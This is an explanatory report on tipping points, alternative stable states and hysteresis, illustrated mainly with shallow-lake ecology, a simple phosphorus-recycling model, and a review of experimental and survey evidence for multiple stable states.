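# Tipping points, alternative stable states and hysteresis in social and technological systems

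## What do "tipping point", "alternative stable states" and "hysteresis" mean?

A tipping point is a threshold past which feedback inside a system carries it to a different state. The idea belongs to a theory of systems that barely respond to slowly growing pressure, then change a great deal in a short time, and may stay changed after the pressure eases. Ecologists began developing this theory in the late 1960s. Researchers in other fields, from climate science to economics, have since adopted its vocabulary, and some people now apply it to the spread of AI, to institutions that hand decisions over to AI systems, and to the skills people may lose by relying on them. The term usually appears with two others, "alternative stable states" and "hysteresis". Writers often use one of the three where they mean another, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to reverse a change by removing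 its cause.

### A lake that stayed murky

The standard example is a shallow lake. Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, had clear water and submerged plants for many years while the inflow of nutrients slowly rose. The water grew cloudier until, in the late 1960s, too little light reached the plants. They disappeared and the lake turned murky. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, analysed the long record of what followed. The plant-dominated state had vanished when total phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and it returned only when phosphorus was below 0.10. On those figures, at 0.15 the lake was clear while phosphorus was rising and murky while it was falling.

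Nutrient inflow is the driver in this story: the outside condition that changes slowly and pushes the system. The state is whatever the driver acts on, in this case the clarity of the water and the amount of plant life. Scheffer and Carpenter, in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (2003), require a driver to be truly external to the system, or at least to change much more slowly than the system does. Without that rule nobody could say that two states exist "under the same conditions", because the conditions would be part of the state. (By this standard phosphorus in the water is a slightly awkward measure, since lake sediment stores nutrients from earlier years and can release them later.)

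The change ran away because of a reinforcing feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Submerged plants keep water clear by holding down sediment and suppressing algae, but murky water shades the plants. Fewer plants therefore make the water murkier, which leaves even fewer plants. Most of the literature calls this "positive feedback", though "positive" doesn't mean good. Van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Do You Mean, ‘Tipping Point’?* that the loop amplifies change even though plants and murky water harm each other, and that it can drive recovery just as well as decline, since more plants make the water clearer, which lets still more plants grow.

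At some levels of inflow, the lake can settle into either of two alternative stable states. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) describe these as contrasting states that may persist, potentially indefinitely, under the same external conditions. The word "stable" applies only loosely to living systems. Fish and algae populations rise and fall with the seasons even when little else changes, and Scheffer and Carpenter prefer the terms "regimes" or "attractors". Each stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the system settles into that state. At an intermediate nutrient level, a lake that starts with dense plants ends up clear and one that starts with a few scattered plants ends up murky.

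Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on past values of the driver, so returning the driver to an earlier value does not necessarily restore the earlier state. In Lake Veluwe, the plants died when phosphorus rose to 0.20, and managers had to lower it to 0.10 to get them back.

This is the textbook reading of shallow lakes, but some ecologists dispute it. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, find that work across northern Europe and North America generally supports it, while other researchers attribute the observed shifts to outside disturbances or to long-lasting but temporary phases. This report later describes tests that could settle such a dispute. The terms are useful either way because they clarify what the two sides disagree about.

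### The ball and the cup

Ecologists usually explain these ideas with a picture of a ball resting in one of several cups in a hilly landscape. The ball's position represents the state of the system. Each cup is a basin of attraction, and its lowest point is a stable state. After a small nudge, the ball rolls back to that point.

*Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington, 2003) describes two ways the ball can move from one cup to another. Something can push the ball over the ridge while the landscape stays the same, or the landscape can change so that the ball's cup grows shallower and finally disappears.

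Shallow lakes can change state in both ways. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, reports that temporarily reducing the fish stock can often switch a murky lake to a stable clear state. This is a push, because the fish population can recover afterwards and the water stays clear. Rising nutrient inflow changes the landscape instead. It makes the clear-water cup shallower year by year, and the fold is the level of inflow at which the cup vanishes. The ball then rolls into the other cup even without a push.

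A gradual change in a driver and a sudden push tend to work together. The slope of the cup sets how fast the ball rolls back after a nudge, and its width sets how large a push the ball can take without leaving the cup. A driver can reduce both while the ball hardly moves, so the system looks healthy even as it becomes fragile. Scheffer and Carpenter give the example of Caribbean coral reefs. Nutrients from changed land use favoured algae, but grazing fish kept the algae down. After people fished out the grazers, a sea urchin ate the algae instead. Then a disease struck the urchins and algae rapidly overgrew most of the reefs, which none of the specialists who had studied them for decades had foreseen. The disease triggered the shift, but decades of fishing and nutrient run-off had made the reefs vulnerable to it.

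Whether something counts as a push or as a change of landscape is partly up to the modeller. Beisner and colleagues use fishing as an example. If boats take their catch regardless of how many fish remain, fishing is an outside condition and belongs to the landscape. If the fleet responds quickly to the stock, catching more when fish are plentiful and staying in port when they are scarce, fishing is part of the system and belongs with the ball. Modellers face the same choice with prices, wages and laws, which all react to the behaviour they influence.

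Strictly, hysteresis applies only when the landscape changes and then changes back. On a fixed landscape there is no driver to restore. Even when the landscape does change, Beisner and colleagues point out, a stable state may return by the same route by which it left. They therefore deny that hysteresis is necessary for alternative stable states, though the two often occur together. Scheffer and Carpenter use the term more loosely, at one point to mean the existence of more than one stable state. The narrower meaning is more useful for policy because it concerns what happens when someone returns the driver to its earlier level.

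### Where the idea came from

The botanist A. S. Watt suggested in 1947 that plant communities could take different forms in similar surroundings. Richard Lewontin supplied the theory in a 1969 paper, *The Meaning of Stability*. He proposed that ecologists adopt mathematicians' formal definitions of stability for dynamical systems, and pointed out that a community could be stable against small disturbances but not all disturbances. If its governing equations are nonlinear (roughly, if effects are not proportional to causes), several stable mixtures of the same species may be possible.

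Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, applied this idea to real ecosystems. He called the basins "domains of attraction" and distinguished two properties that are often confused. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and a system that returns faster is more stable. Resilience is the ability to absorb disturbance and still maintain the same relationships. The population of the spruce budworm, an insect of Canadian forests, fluctuates, and so does its supply of trees. Holling argued that these fluctuations keep the whole community in existence, so it has low stability but enormous resilience.

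Holling's evidence varied in quality. The best included a 17-year grazing experiment on arid rangeland in the western United States. Cattle and fire prevention had let shrubs and trees invade the grass, and once the trees were dense enough to use up the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back. Much of the rest was catch records and case histories without controls, and Holling called his sample "inevitably biased". Robert May's work of 1977 then shifted attention from pushes to slow changes in the environment, and most of the present interest in drivers and folds comes from that shift.

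### Five things that resemble hysteresis

A steep response is the pattern most easily mistaken for hysteresis. A bath overflows when the water reaches the rim and stops when the water falls back below it. The threshold is sharp, but there is only one state for each water level, so returning the driver to its earlier value also returns the system to its earlier state. Scheffer and Carpenter stress that a lake can respond to nutrients smoothly, steeply or with hysteresis, depending on its depth. A sudden jump in a record is therefore weak evidence of hysteresis by itself, because it may come from a steep response or from an unmeasured jump in the driver.

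Fast S-shaped growth does not by itself show hysteresis, though it can look like tipping on a chart. Suppose a streaming service halves its price and subscriptions spread through a town by word of mouth, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all once everyone who wants the service has it. The growth curve plots subscriptions against time, but hysteresis depends on how they respond to the driver, which here is the price. If the company restored the old price and subscriptions fell back to their original number, there would be no hysteresis, however steep the growth had been, but there might be if most of the new subscribers stayed.

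Slow recovery causes the most trouble in practice, because it can look like a second stable state. A thick-walled stone house stays hot for days after a heatwave ends, and anyone who measured it on the first cool evening might conclude that it had settled into a new hot state. Holling describes lakes that returned gradually to less extreme conditions after towns diverted their sewage, at a pace set by the nutrients stored in the sediment. *On Tipping Points and Regime Shifts in Ecosystems*, an ecologist's blog post, describes a hypothetical lake that stays "pea soup" for a very long time after the fertiliser stops, and treats this as the mark of a sharp transition. How long a system must go without recovering before this suggests a second stable state depends on how fast the system normally changes. Before 1930, heavy fishing reduced the sturgeon of the Great Lakes, the herring of Lake Erie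 and the whitefish of Lake Huron, and none of them recovered when the fishing eased. Holling thought this unremarkable for sturgeon, which grow slowly and mature late. He thought it a sign of a second stable state for herring and whitefish, and the herring had also declined before the worst deterioration of the water.

Irreversibility is stronger than hysteresis because no feasible value of the driver brings the old state back. A boiled egg, for example, stays boiled even if it is cooled to freezing. With hysteresis the old state can be restored, though the process may be long and expensive. Lake Veluwe recovered once phosphorus fell below 0.10 milligrams per litre. In ecology, the irreversible case is extinction. Holling describes a density below which a population will die out whatever happens next, for instance because the remaining animals cannot find mates. Whether an extinction is irreversible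 depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, since a species that has vanished from one lake may return from another.

Hysteresis is one kind of path dependence. When the first few people cross a new lawn, they leave a faint line that others follow, and within a year it becomes a path. If they had taken another route, the path would be elsewhere. The order of early events made the difference, and no driver changed that could now be reversed. In *Historical Events Can Influence Community Structure*, Sutherland (1989) recalls finding something similar under a laboratory dock in North Carolina. He hung tiles in the sea in successive months, and entirely different communities of animals grew on them, depending on whose larvae arrived first. Residents then kept newcomers out. This is good evidence that history matters, but weaker evidence for alternative stable states. Paige and colleagues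 note that Sutherland could not replicate his results, and Scheffer and Carpenter object that a crust of animals that lasts only until the first settlers die of old age should not count as a stable state unless it can renew itself.

### The quarrel over "tipping point"

The oldest use of "tipping point" that van Nes and colleagues could find was in studies of racial segregation in American cities in the 1950s, and the phrase stayed in that field for decades. Its popularity in science rose sharply after 2000, when Malcolm Gladwell published his bestseller *The Tipping Point*, which they think was the likely cause.

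"Tipping point" gained several meanings as it became popular. Many people use it for any abrupt change, and others for any threshold. Jax, in *Thresholds, tipping points and limits*, proposes keeping "threshold" as the more general word. Among specialists, van Nes and colleagues found two narrower definitions, which match the two ways of moving the ball. Some authors define the tipping point as the critical value of an outside condition, at which a cup disappears, and others define it as the top of the ridge between two cups. In a lake, the first is a level of nutrient inflow and the second is a level of murkiness, so two scientists could correctly give different tipping points for the same lake.

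Van Nes and colleagues would drop both restrictions and speak of a tipping point wherever "accelerating change caused by a positive feedback drives the system to a new state". They prefer this definition because observers of a financial panic or a dying forest can often see the runaway feedback but can seldom tell which mathematical scenario is behind it. The definition still excludes changes that lack this feedback, even serious ones. Dakos (2024), who uses the definition in a presentation, gives the example of a fish population that declines year after year in proportion to pollution.

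Some ecologists distrust the whole framework. In *A tipping point for tipping points*, Jenkins and Lacoursière argue that much of what their colleagues have written about tipping points rests on models from predator–prey theory and "is not readily defended". They are questioning how far the theory applies to nature, so no choice of definition can answer their objection.

As defined at the start, a "tipping point" is a threshold past which feedback inside the system carries it to a different state. This definition is close to the one van Nes and colleagues proposed and covers both the pushed ball and the vanishing cup, but it requires a threshold. The streaming service would qualify only if word of mouth would have died out had the price or the number of subscribers not reached some threshold. "Regime shift" means a large and lasting change that someone has observed, whatever its cause. A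 system that has passed a tipping point may still return to its earlier state when the driver does. Whether it will depends on hysteresis, which requires separate evidence.

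## How can a gradual change cause a jump that does not reverse?

A gradual change can cause a lasting jump when feedback inside a system is strong enough to hold it in its new state after the outside pressure eases. A one-line model of a lake makes it possible to calculate how strong that feedback has to be:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

The model is derived from *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999). This version comes from *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000), whose choice of units leaves only two parameters.

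Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the lake's algae, so a high x means murky water, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The driver, a, is the inflow of phosphorus from farms and sewage. The lake loses phosphorus because some sinks, some flows out and some ends up in other living things. In the model, this loss is proportional to x and is written bx, where b is the loss rate.

The last term is recycling, the phosphorus that returns to the water from the sediment. Algae rotting on the lake bed use up oxygen, and mud without oxygen releases phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Recycling is negligible in clear water, climbs steeply as the water gets murkier and then levels off. It increases twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2, as x increases fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5. It then reaches 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.9 at x = 3.

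These numbers are in the model's own units, not milligrams per litre. In these units, b is the loss rate relative to the strength of recycling, so a low b means strong feedback.

### Where gains equal losses

The lake is at equilibrium when its gains (inflow plus recycling) equal its losses. Multiplying out the equation turns this condition into a cubic:

x³ − ((1 + a)/b)x² + x − a/b = 0

With b = 0.52 and a = 0.05, this cubic has three solutions, at about x = 0.13, 0.58 and 1.31. At x = 0.58, recycling adds 0.25 and the inflow adds 0.05, which balances the lake's loss of 0.30. At x = 1.31, the lake loses 0.68, of which recycling replaces 0.63 and the inflow only 0.05.

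The middle equilibrium is unstable. If a disturbance lowers x from 0.58 to 0.50, gains are 0.25 and losses are 0.26, so x keeps falling to 0.13. If it raises x to 0.70 instead, gains are 0.379 and losses are 0.364, so x keeps rising to 1.31. The outer two equilibria are stable, because a small rise in x there increases losses by more than it increases recycling. In the ball-and-cups picture, 0.13 and 1.31 are the bottoms of the two cups and 0.58 is the ridge between them.

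### Raising the inflow and lowering it again

As the inflow rises slowly, the clear state and the ridge move toward each other. At a = 0.07, the clear state has risen to x = 0.24, which is still fairly clear, and the ridge has fallen to 0.40. They meet at x = 0.31 when the inflow reaches about 0.074, and both disappear. This is the fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Just above this inflow, gains exceed losses all the way up to the murky state, so a small increase in inflow sends x from 0.31 to about 1.44, more than quadrupling the phosphorus in the algae.

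Lowering the inflow to 0.07 does little, because the murky state still exists, at x = 1.42. It also exists at 0.05, and it meets the ridge and disappears only when the inflow falls below about 0.020. At that point x drops to about 0.04. To clear the lake, the inflow has to fall by nearly three quarters from the level at which the lake turned murky.

Once the lake is clear again, the inflow can go back up to anything below 0.074, so the deep cut need not be permanent. In an example from Mäler and colleagues with b = 0.60, two communities share a lake and each looks after its own interests. They can end up with clear water at an inflow of 0.101 or murky water at 0.211. If they start in the murky outcome and agree to cooperate, the best inflow for both together is 0.100, but cutting straight to that level would leave the lake murky. They first have to cut to about 0.090, wait for the water to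 clear, and then raise the inflow to 0.100.

How far the inflow must fall depends on b:

| Loss rate b | Clear state disappears above | Murky state disappears below | Response to inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.062 | never | irreversible jump |
| 0.50 | 0.067 | zero inflow | borderline |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | jump, with a deep cut needed to reverse it |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | jump, with a small extra cut needed to reverse it |
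| 0.70 | no fold | no fold | smooth but steep |

At b = 0.48, a murky lake with no inflow stays at x = 1.33, where losses and recycling are both 0.64. At exactly b = 0.50, cutting the inflow to zero lowers x to 1, where it stays unless another disturbance pushes it lower. Above b = 3√3/8 (about 0.65), the steepest slope of the recycling curve, losses always rise faster than recycling as x increases, so there can be only one equilibrium. A small change in inflow can still have a large effect. With b = 0.70, raising the inflow by a fifth, from 0.142 to 0.170, doubles x from 0.4 to 0.8, but reversing the increase brings x back to 0.4.

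Recycling is at work in every row of the table, yet the response can be smooth, a reversible jump or an irreversible one. Finding a reinforcing feedback therefore does not establish that a system has alternative stable states. Paige and colleagues describe such feedback as necessary but not sufficient, and credit Soulé with proving in 2003 that it is necessary in a broad class of models. The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback relative to whatever opposes it, which is hard to know in advance. Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of the lake model's parameters vary considerably between lakes.

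Mäler and colleagues point out that a change in b could restore the lake even where cutting the inflow to zero would not. For instance, managers could release a type of fish that alters the food web.

### Shocks and speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three routes to tipping. A system can cross a fold, random shocks can push it over the ridge, or outside conditions can change too fast for it to keep up.

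In the lake model, a gradual rise in phosphorus inflow means that a smaller shock can turn a clear lake murky. With b = 0.52 and an inflow of 0.05, a storm would have to wash in enough phosphorus to raise x by 0.45. At an inflow of 0.07, a rise of 0.16 is enough. A community that values both farming and clean water may still have good reason to run a lake close to its limit. Mäler and colleagues calculate the best constant inflow for such a community. With b = 0.60 and the weights they chose, that inflow is only 2 per cent below the fold. They warn that a small mistake there could cause large losses.

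A system can also tip because conditions change too fast. If you carry a marble in a shallow bowl and move the bowl slowly, the marble stays near the bottom, but if you jerk the bowl sideways, the marble goes over the rim, even though the bowl hasn't changed shape. Ashwin and colleagues model this with the equation dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, in which μ is a fixed positive number and λ is an outside condition that rises at a constant rate r. The stable state and the ridge both move as λ rises, but the distance between them stays the same, so there is no fold to cross. If y = x + λ, which measures x relative to the moving bowl, then dy/dt = y² − μ + r. When r is less than μ, y has a stable resting point and x follows the moving state at a fixed distance. When r is greater than μ, y has no resting point, so x crosses the ridge and keeps growing.

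The same paper finds this behaviour in a simple climate model, which balances the sunlight an ocean-covered planet absorbs against the heat it radiates. Two settings that control how much sunlight the planet reflects move smoothly from one pair of values to another. With the same start and end values, the temperature recovers if the settings change at a rate of 0.18 per year but runs away at 0.19. Random shocks alone can also tip the model, as can a slow fall in incoming sunlight that takes it across a fold.

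Some systems with a fold cannot tip through speed. In the lake model with b = 0.52, the clear state never lies above x = 0.31 and the ridge never lies below it, so a lake that lags behind a fast-rising inflow stays on the clear side of the ridge as long as the inflow stays below the fold. A system can tip through speed even if it has no alternative stable states. Ashwin and colleagues give an example in which a single stable state attracts every starting point, but a fast enough change still throws the system far from it. Since shocks and speed can tip a system without any stable state losing its stability, they see no reason to expect the usual early warning methods to work in those cases.

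### Crossing a fold and coming back

A driver can sometimes cross a fold briefly without causing a lasting shift. Just above the fold, the clear cup has gone, but the ground there is almost flat, so the ball rolls slowly. If the inflow falls back below the fold soon enough, the ridge reappears ahead of the ball and the ball rolls back to where it started.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how much time there is. For a slow driver that rises smoothly over the fold and falls again, a system avoids tipping if approximately

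d × R × t² ≤ 16

where R is the furthest the driver goes past the fold and t is the time it spends there. The remaining quantity, d, is a property of the system. To find it, take the rate at which the system recovers from a small nudge just below the fold, square it, and divide by the driver's distance from the fold.

For the lake model with b = 0.52, d is about 2.1. An inflow that peaks 0.01 above the fold can stay above it for about 27 time units without tipping the lake. For comparison, a clear lake at an inflow of 0.05 recovers about two thirds of a small nudge in four time units. If the inflow peaks four times as far above the fold, the permitted time halves.

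Ritchie and colleagues tested the rule on a model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. The reflected share is 0.47 today and the fold is at about 0.53. The modelled monsoon continued when the share exceeded the fold by 0.02 for 11 time units, but shut down when the share exceeded it by 0.03 for 13.3 time units.

*Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) confirms the rule for shallow overshoots but finds that the permitted time shrinks faster for larger ones. Ritchie and colleagues also show that with enough random disturbance, a system may tip even if the driver turns back before it reaches the fold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to cases where a slow system pushes a faster one over its fold.

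### A passing phase that looks permanent

The slow drift that lets a system survive an overshoot also makes it hard to tell whether the system is stable. Suppose managers of a murky lake with b = 0.52 and an inflow of 0.05 cut the inflow to 0.0186, just below the level at which the murky state disappears. The lake will clear without further help, but x takes about 190 time units to fall from 1.31 to 0.2, and it spends most of that time close to 0.96, the value at which the murky state disappeared. Cutting the inflow to 0.0156 instead would shorten the wait to about 87 units, and stopping it would shorten the wait to about 32.

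Mathematicians call the remnant of a vanished stable state a ghost. *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification* (2021) examines one in a simple ecological model and explains why, close to the fold, such delays are proportional to one over the square root of the distance past the fold. Going four times as far past it roughly halves the delay, as in the lake.

Anyone who measured the lake at an inflow of 0.0186 after 50 time units would probably conclude that the cut had failed. In *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems*, Francis, Abbott and colleagues simulated managers who check a murky lake every five years and cut the inflow again if it has not cleared. Larger cuts shortened the wait. Managers could also wait without cutting further, but only if they knew that the murky state was a ghost and would eventually end.

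Ghosts are one cause of long transients. *Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) defines a long transient as behaviour that lasts far longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the lifespan of its species, and then changes while all outside conditions stay the same. Sometimes the change is abrupt. An observer who sees a sudden shift after a long period of stability might well look for a recent cause when there is none. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* describes this pattern in a model of people and nature that collapses long after passing a tipping point, without any recent disturbance.

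Another cause is a state that attracts a system from most directions but repels it slowly in one. Similarly, a ball rolling along a ridge towards a pass slows down near the pass and may linger there before it drops into one of the valleys. Francis and colleagues think this may explain an experiment at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. Researchers added nitrogen to grassland for several years, and two European grasses displaced a diverse mix of native ones. The European grasses stayed dominant for decades after the nitrogen stopped, even once soil nitrogen had returned to its original low level. The invaded grassland may be a second stable state, which would not recover without intervention, or it may be recovering very slowly. The record fits both explanations. The diverse mix recovered quickly in similar plots in England, where people mowed twice a year and removed the cuttings, but mowing could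 work under either explanation.

Noise makes the diagnosis even harder. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) notes that noise can shorten the delay near a ghost, and can also produce what looks like a long transient by knocking a system back and forth between two real stable states.

### What a single variable leaves out

The model assumes that the sediment's store of phosphorus never changes, but real sediment accumulates phosphorus while the inflow is high. According to lecture slides from ICTP, a research centre in Trieste, this build-up makes the clear state less resilient and the murky state more resilient. In the model's terms, b falls while the lake is murky. A lake that would have recovered after a deep cut in inflow in its first murky year might be beyond recovery thirty years later. Farm soil also stores phosphorus and keeps releasing it after farmers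 stop adding more, so a policy that cuts fertiliser use may take a long time to reduce the inflow.

Adding detail to a model does not necessarily remove the hysteresis. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* uses a model that includes the lake's whole food web, and it still has two stable states when the phosphorus inflow is between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day. However, this is still a model result, and it depends on the feedbacks the modellers chose to include.

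The equation assumes that the lake is the same everywhere, but a lake that varies from place to place can change in several smaller steps. Suppose it has two bays that exchange little water, the first with b = 0.52 and the second with b = 0.60. As the inflow rises, the first bay turns murky at 0.074 and the second at 0.102. With hundreds of different patches, the steps would blur into a smooth curve. Scheffer and Carpenter report that models of varied landscapes behave this way, and that hysteresis can remain even when the curve is smooth. In the two-bay lake, the bays clear at 0.020 and 0.090 as the inflow falls, so the lake's average state follows a different path than it did when the inflow was rising.

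In dry regions, clumps of plants trap water and nutrients that run off the bare ground around them. Scheffer and Carpenter note that this interaction between patches can give a whole landscape alternative stable states even where a single patch would have only one.

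## What evidence would show that a system has alternative stable states?

A lake may have only one stable state even if a model of it has two. To find out, researchers have to disturb the lake, or observe it when something else disturbs it, and see where it settles. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, searched the ecological literature for such experiments and sorted them into four tests.

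### Four experimental tests

The test for discontinuity is a direct test for hysteresis. Experimenters raise the driver slowly until the system changes state, then lower it until the system changes back, and record its value at each change. If the two values differ, a steep response cannot be the whole explanation, because it would reverse at the same value. The same tank or pond has to go through the whole sequence, because comparing tanks held at different nutrient levels would show how murkiness depends on nutrients but not whether it also depends on a tank's history.

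If an experiment changes the driver too quickly, a system with only one stable state can appear to show hysteresis. Suppose x always moves towards the driver's current value, a, by the rule dx/dt = (a − x)/5, so there is only one stable state for each value of a. If a rises by 0.01 per unit of time, x trails 0.05 below it, and if a falls at the same speed, x trails 0.05 above it. A plot of x against a would therefore show a loop. Changing a ten times more slowly shrinks the gap between the two paths from 0.10 to 0.01, whereas true hysteresis would leave a gap however slowly the driver moved. Scheffer and Carpenter warn that some such loop always appears unless the system responds much faster than the driver changes. Changing the driver slowly enough makes the test time-consuming, and Schröder and colleagues found only one conclusive example, in baker's yeast.

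To test for non-recovery, experimenters disturb the state of the system without changing the driver. They remove a predator or clear a patch of shore, stop interfering, and measure whether the old community returns. If it doesn't, neither a change in outside conditions nor continuing pressure can be the reason. Ecologists call a brief disturbance like this a pulse, and a sustained change in conditions a press. Paige and colleagues consider a press more informative about hysteresis, but it takes more work because experimenters also have to reverse the change. If they leave the driver at its new value, they learn only that the new state lasts under the new conditions.

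A system's failure to recover doesn't prove that it has alternative stable states. An isolated tank may stay changed because the lost species have no way back in. An experiment may also end before the system has had time to return. Managers of Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands cleared the water by altering its fish stock, and Scheffer and Carpenter report that the lake stayed clear and full of plants for six years before it began to revert. Researchers who stopped observing after five years would have judged the restoration a success.

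To test for divergence, experimenters set up several copies of a system under identical conditions, start them in different states and measure whether they stay different. The identical conditions rule out the environment as the cause of any difference. In one experiment that Scheffer and Carpenter describe, a floating plant and a submerged plant competed in identical conditions, and the starting amount of each determined the outcome.

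A negative result in this test is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the driver may have been outside the range in which both states exist. In the lake model with b = 0.52, two ponds that started at x = 0.2 and x = 1.2 would settle into different states only if the inflow were between 0.020 and 0.074. Schröder and colleagues cite an experiment on pond animals in which the starting mix of predators and prey affected the outcome only at intermediate levels of productivity.

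To test for random divergence, experimenters start all copies of the system in the same state and treat them alike, so that only chance can make them differ. If some copies settle into one state and some into another, outside conditions can't explain the split, because they were the same for every copy. Chaotic fluctuations could also drive identical copies apart, but each copy would then be expected to wander differently rather than settle into one of a few shared patterns. This test reveals little about the mechanism, so experimenters usually need to follow it with other tests.

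### What 35 experiments found

The review covered 35 experiments and classed 14 as invalid, mostly because they were too short. Of the 21 valid experiments, 13 found alternative stable states and eight found none.

| Test | Experiments | Valid | Found alternative stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-recovery | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Divergence | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Random divergence | 5 | 4 | 3 |
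| All | 35 | 21 | 13 |

Six of the 13 positive experiments had minor flaws in their methods or results. Schröder and colleagues accepted these experiments because other studies of the same systems supported them and because most had run for several generations.

Ten of the 12 valid laboratory experiments were positive (83 per cent), compared with three of the nine valid field experiments (33 per cent). The samples are small, but if laboratory and field systems were equally likely to test positive, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance only about three times in a hundred.

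The gap has two main explanations. Field experiments may more often miss alternative stable states that exist, because they are harder to control and tend to involve long-lived animals such as mussels and fish. Or laboratories may create such states by putting together artificial mixtures of species and protecting them from the weather and other disturbances that would keep a natural system from settling into any stable state. The evidence in the review does not show which explanation is right. The review also found no pattern across habitats or types of organism that predicts which systems have alternative stable states, and concluded that each system needs its own test.

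### The same environment, for long enough

Two of the criteria behind these judgements come from a dispute about marine animals. *Multiple "stable" states and the conservation of marine ecosystems* (Knowlton, 2004) recounts how Connell and Sousa, in 1983, rejected the examples of alternative stable states that ecologists had published by then. In some, the two communities lived under different physical conditions. In others, nobody had observed the communities for long enough, or the difference lasted only as long as people kept causing it.

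In 1984, Peterson qualified the requirement that conditions be identical, because organisms often change their surroundings. Ghost shrimp, for example, prefer coarse sediment, and their burrowing makes sediment coarser. A biologist who found shrimp in coarse sand and clams in fine sand might conclude that the type of sand determined which animal lived there, even if the sand differed only because of which animal had arrived first. Different conditions therefore do not rule out alternative stable states if the inhabitants created the difference, but experiments have to show that the organisms alter the conditions.

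Sometimes differences in the environment do explain why similar sites have different communities. Some stretches of the Gulf of Maine's shore are covered in mussels and others in seaweed. One group of ecologists interpreted this as alternative stable states. Another group found mussels where the water flowed fast and seaweed where it flowed slowly, as expected if each environment had only one stable community. Knowlton points out that the groups had worked on different kinds of shore, so they could both be right.

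*Phase shifts and stable states* (Dudgeon, Aronson and colleagues, 2010) applies the one-state reading, in which each environment has only one stable state, to coral reefs. If people have changed the environment so that seaweed now dominates, restoring the environment should bring the corals back without hysteresis.

The other requirement is that each state should outlast its original members, which the communities on Sutherland's tiles did not do. To test this, Schröder and colleagues divided the length of observation after the disturbance by the lifespan of the longest-lived species involved, and required a result of at least one. A grassland plot whose longest-lived species is a shrub with a 30-year lifespan would need at least 30 years of observation.

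Such a standard may be too strict. Corals live so long that no research team could follow several generations, and Knowlton suggests that this may be one reason nobody had rigorously confirmed a marine example. In her example of the Caribbean sea urchin, disease killed most of the population in the early 1980s. Each urchin can release a million eggs a month and the disease has mostly not come back, yet the population showed little sign of recovery for about two decades. The urchins may have been stuck at a low density at which eggs and sperm seldom met, or they may have been recovering all along, too slowly at first for anyone to measure. Knowlton doubts that the data to decide between these explanations will ever exist. She argues that the difference may not matter much for conservation, since a feedback that delays recovery for decades is harmful either way.

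That is a good argument for preventing the damage. It helps less once the damage has happened, because we then need to know whether a population is recovering slowly and needs only time, or is trapped and needs help. Petraitis and Dudgeon (2004), in *Detection of alternative stable states in marine communities*, review 20 years of marine tests and report mixed results and conflicting interpretations. Relaxing the criteria would produce more positive results without settling those disagreements.

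### Hints from records and surveys

Most large systems will never be tested in a valid experiment, so researchers look for hints of alternative stable states in existing data. Scheffer and Carpenter describe three such hints and stress that none is conclusive, because each could also come from a system with only one stable state.

A sudden jump in a record over time, such as the shift in many Pacific Ocean populations in the 1970s, is one hint of alternative stable states. But a system with only one stable state could also jump if the temperature jumped, or if it responded steeply to a gradual change. A long cycle can also look like a jump in a short record, and Schröder and colleagues interpreted the Pacific shift this way based on longer data. Statistical tests can help, because a system leaving an unstable state speeds up as it moves away, but they need long records that contain many shifts.

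Another hint is a distribution with two peaks, such as the one for floating plant cover in a survey of 158 Dutch ditches. But the lake model shows that two peaks can also appear when each lake has only one stable state, as it does when b = 0.70. If many such lakes have inflows spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.25, about 27 per cent will have an x between 0.2 and 0.4, 18 per cent between 0.4 and 0.8, and 53 per cent between 0.8 and 1.2. The middle range has fewer lakes because x rises steeply with inflow there, so only a narrow range of inflows leads to it. Scheffer and Carpenter also note that with the small datasets usual in ecology, tests will often detect one peak when there are really two.

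The last hint is that two separate relationships between the system's state and the driver fit the data better than one. For instance, shallow lakes dominated by cyanobacteria (often called blue-green algae) are shadier at a given level of phosphorus than lakes dominated by other algae. An unmeasured difference between the lakes could also produce this pattern. If a survey mixed lakes with b = 0.70 and lakes with b = 0.90, then at an inflow of 0.17 some would have x = 0.8 and others x = 0.26, although no lake had more than one stable state. In a record of a single lake, a new dam could change the relationship by changing how fast the water flowed out.

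Surveys of many places at one moment seem to save decades of waiting. Ecologists call this substituting space for time. According to Paige and colleagues, it assumes that the places share the same general conditions, that they include examples from each basin of attraction, and that each has had time to get close to its stable state. Nothing guarantees that these assumptions hold, and a survey taken soon after a widespread disturbance may mostly record places in transition.

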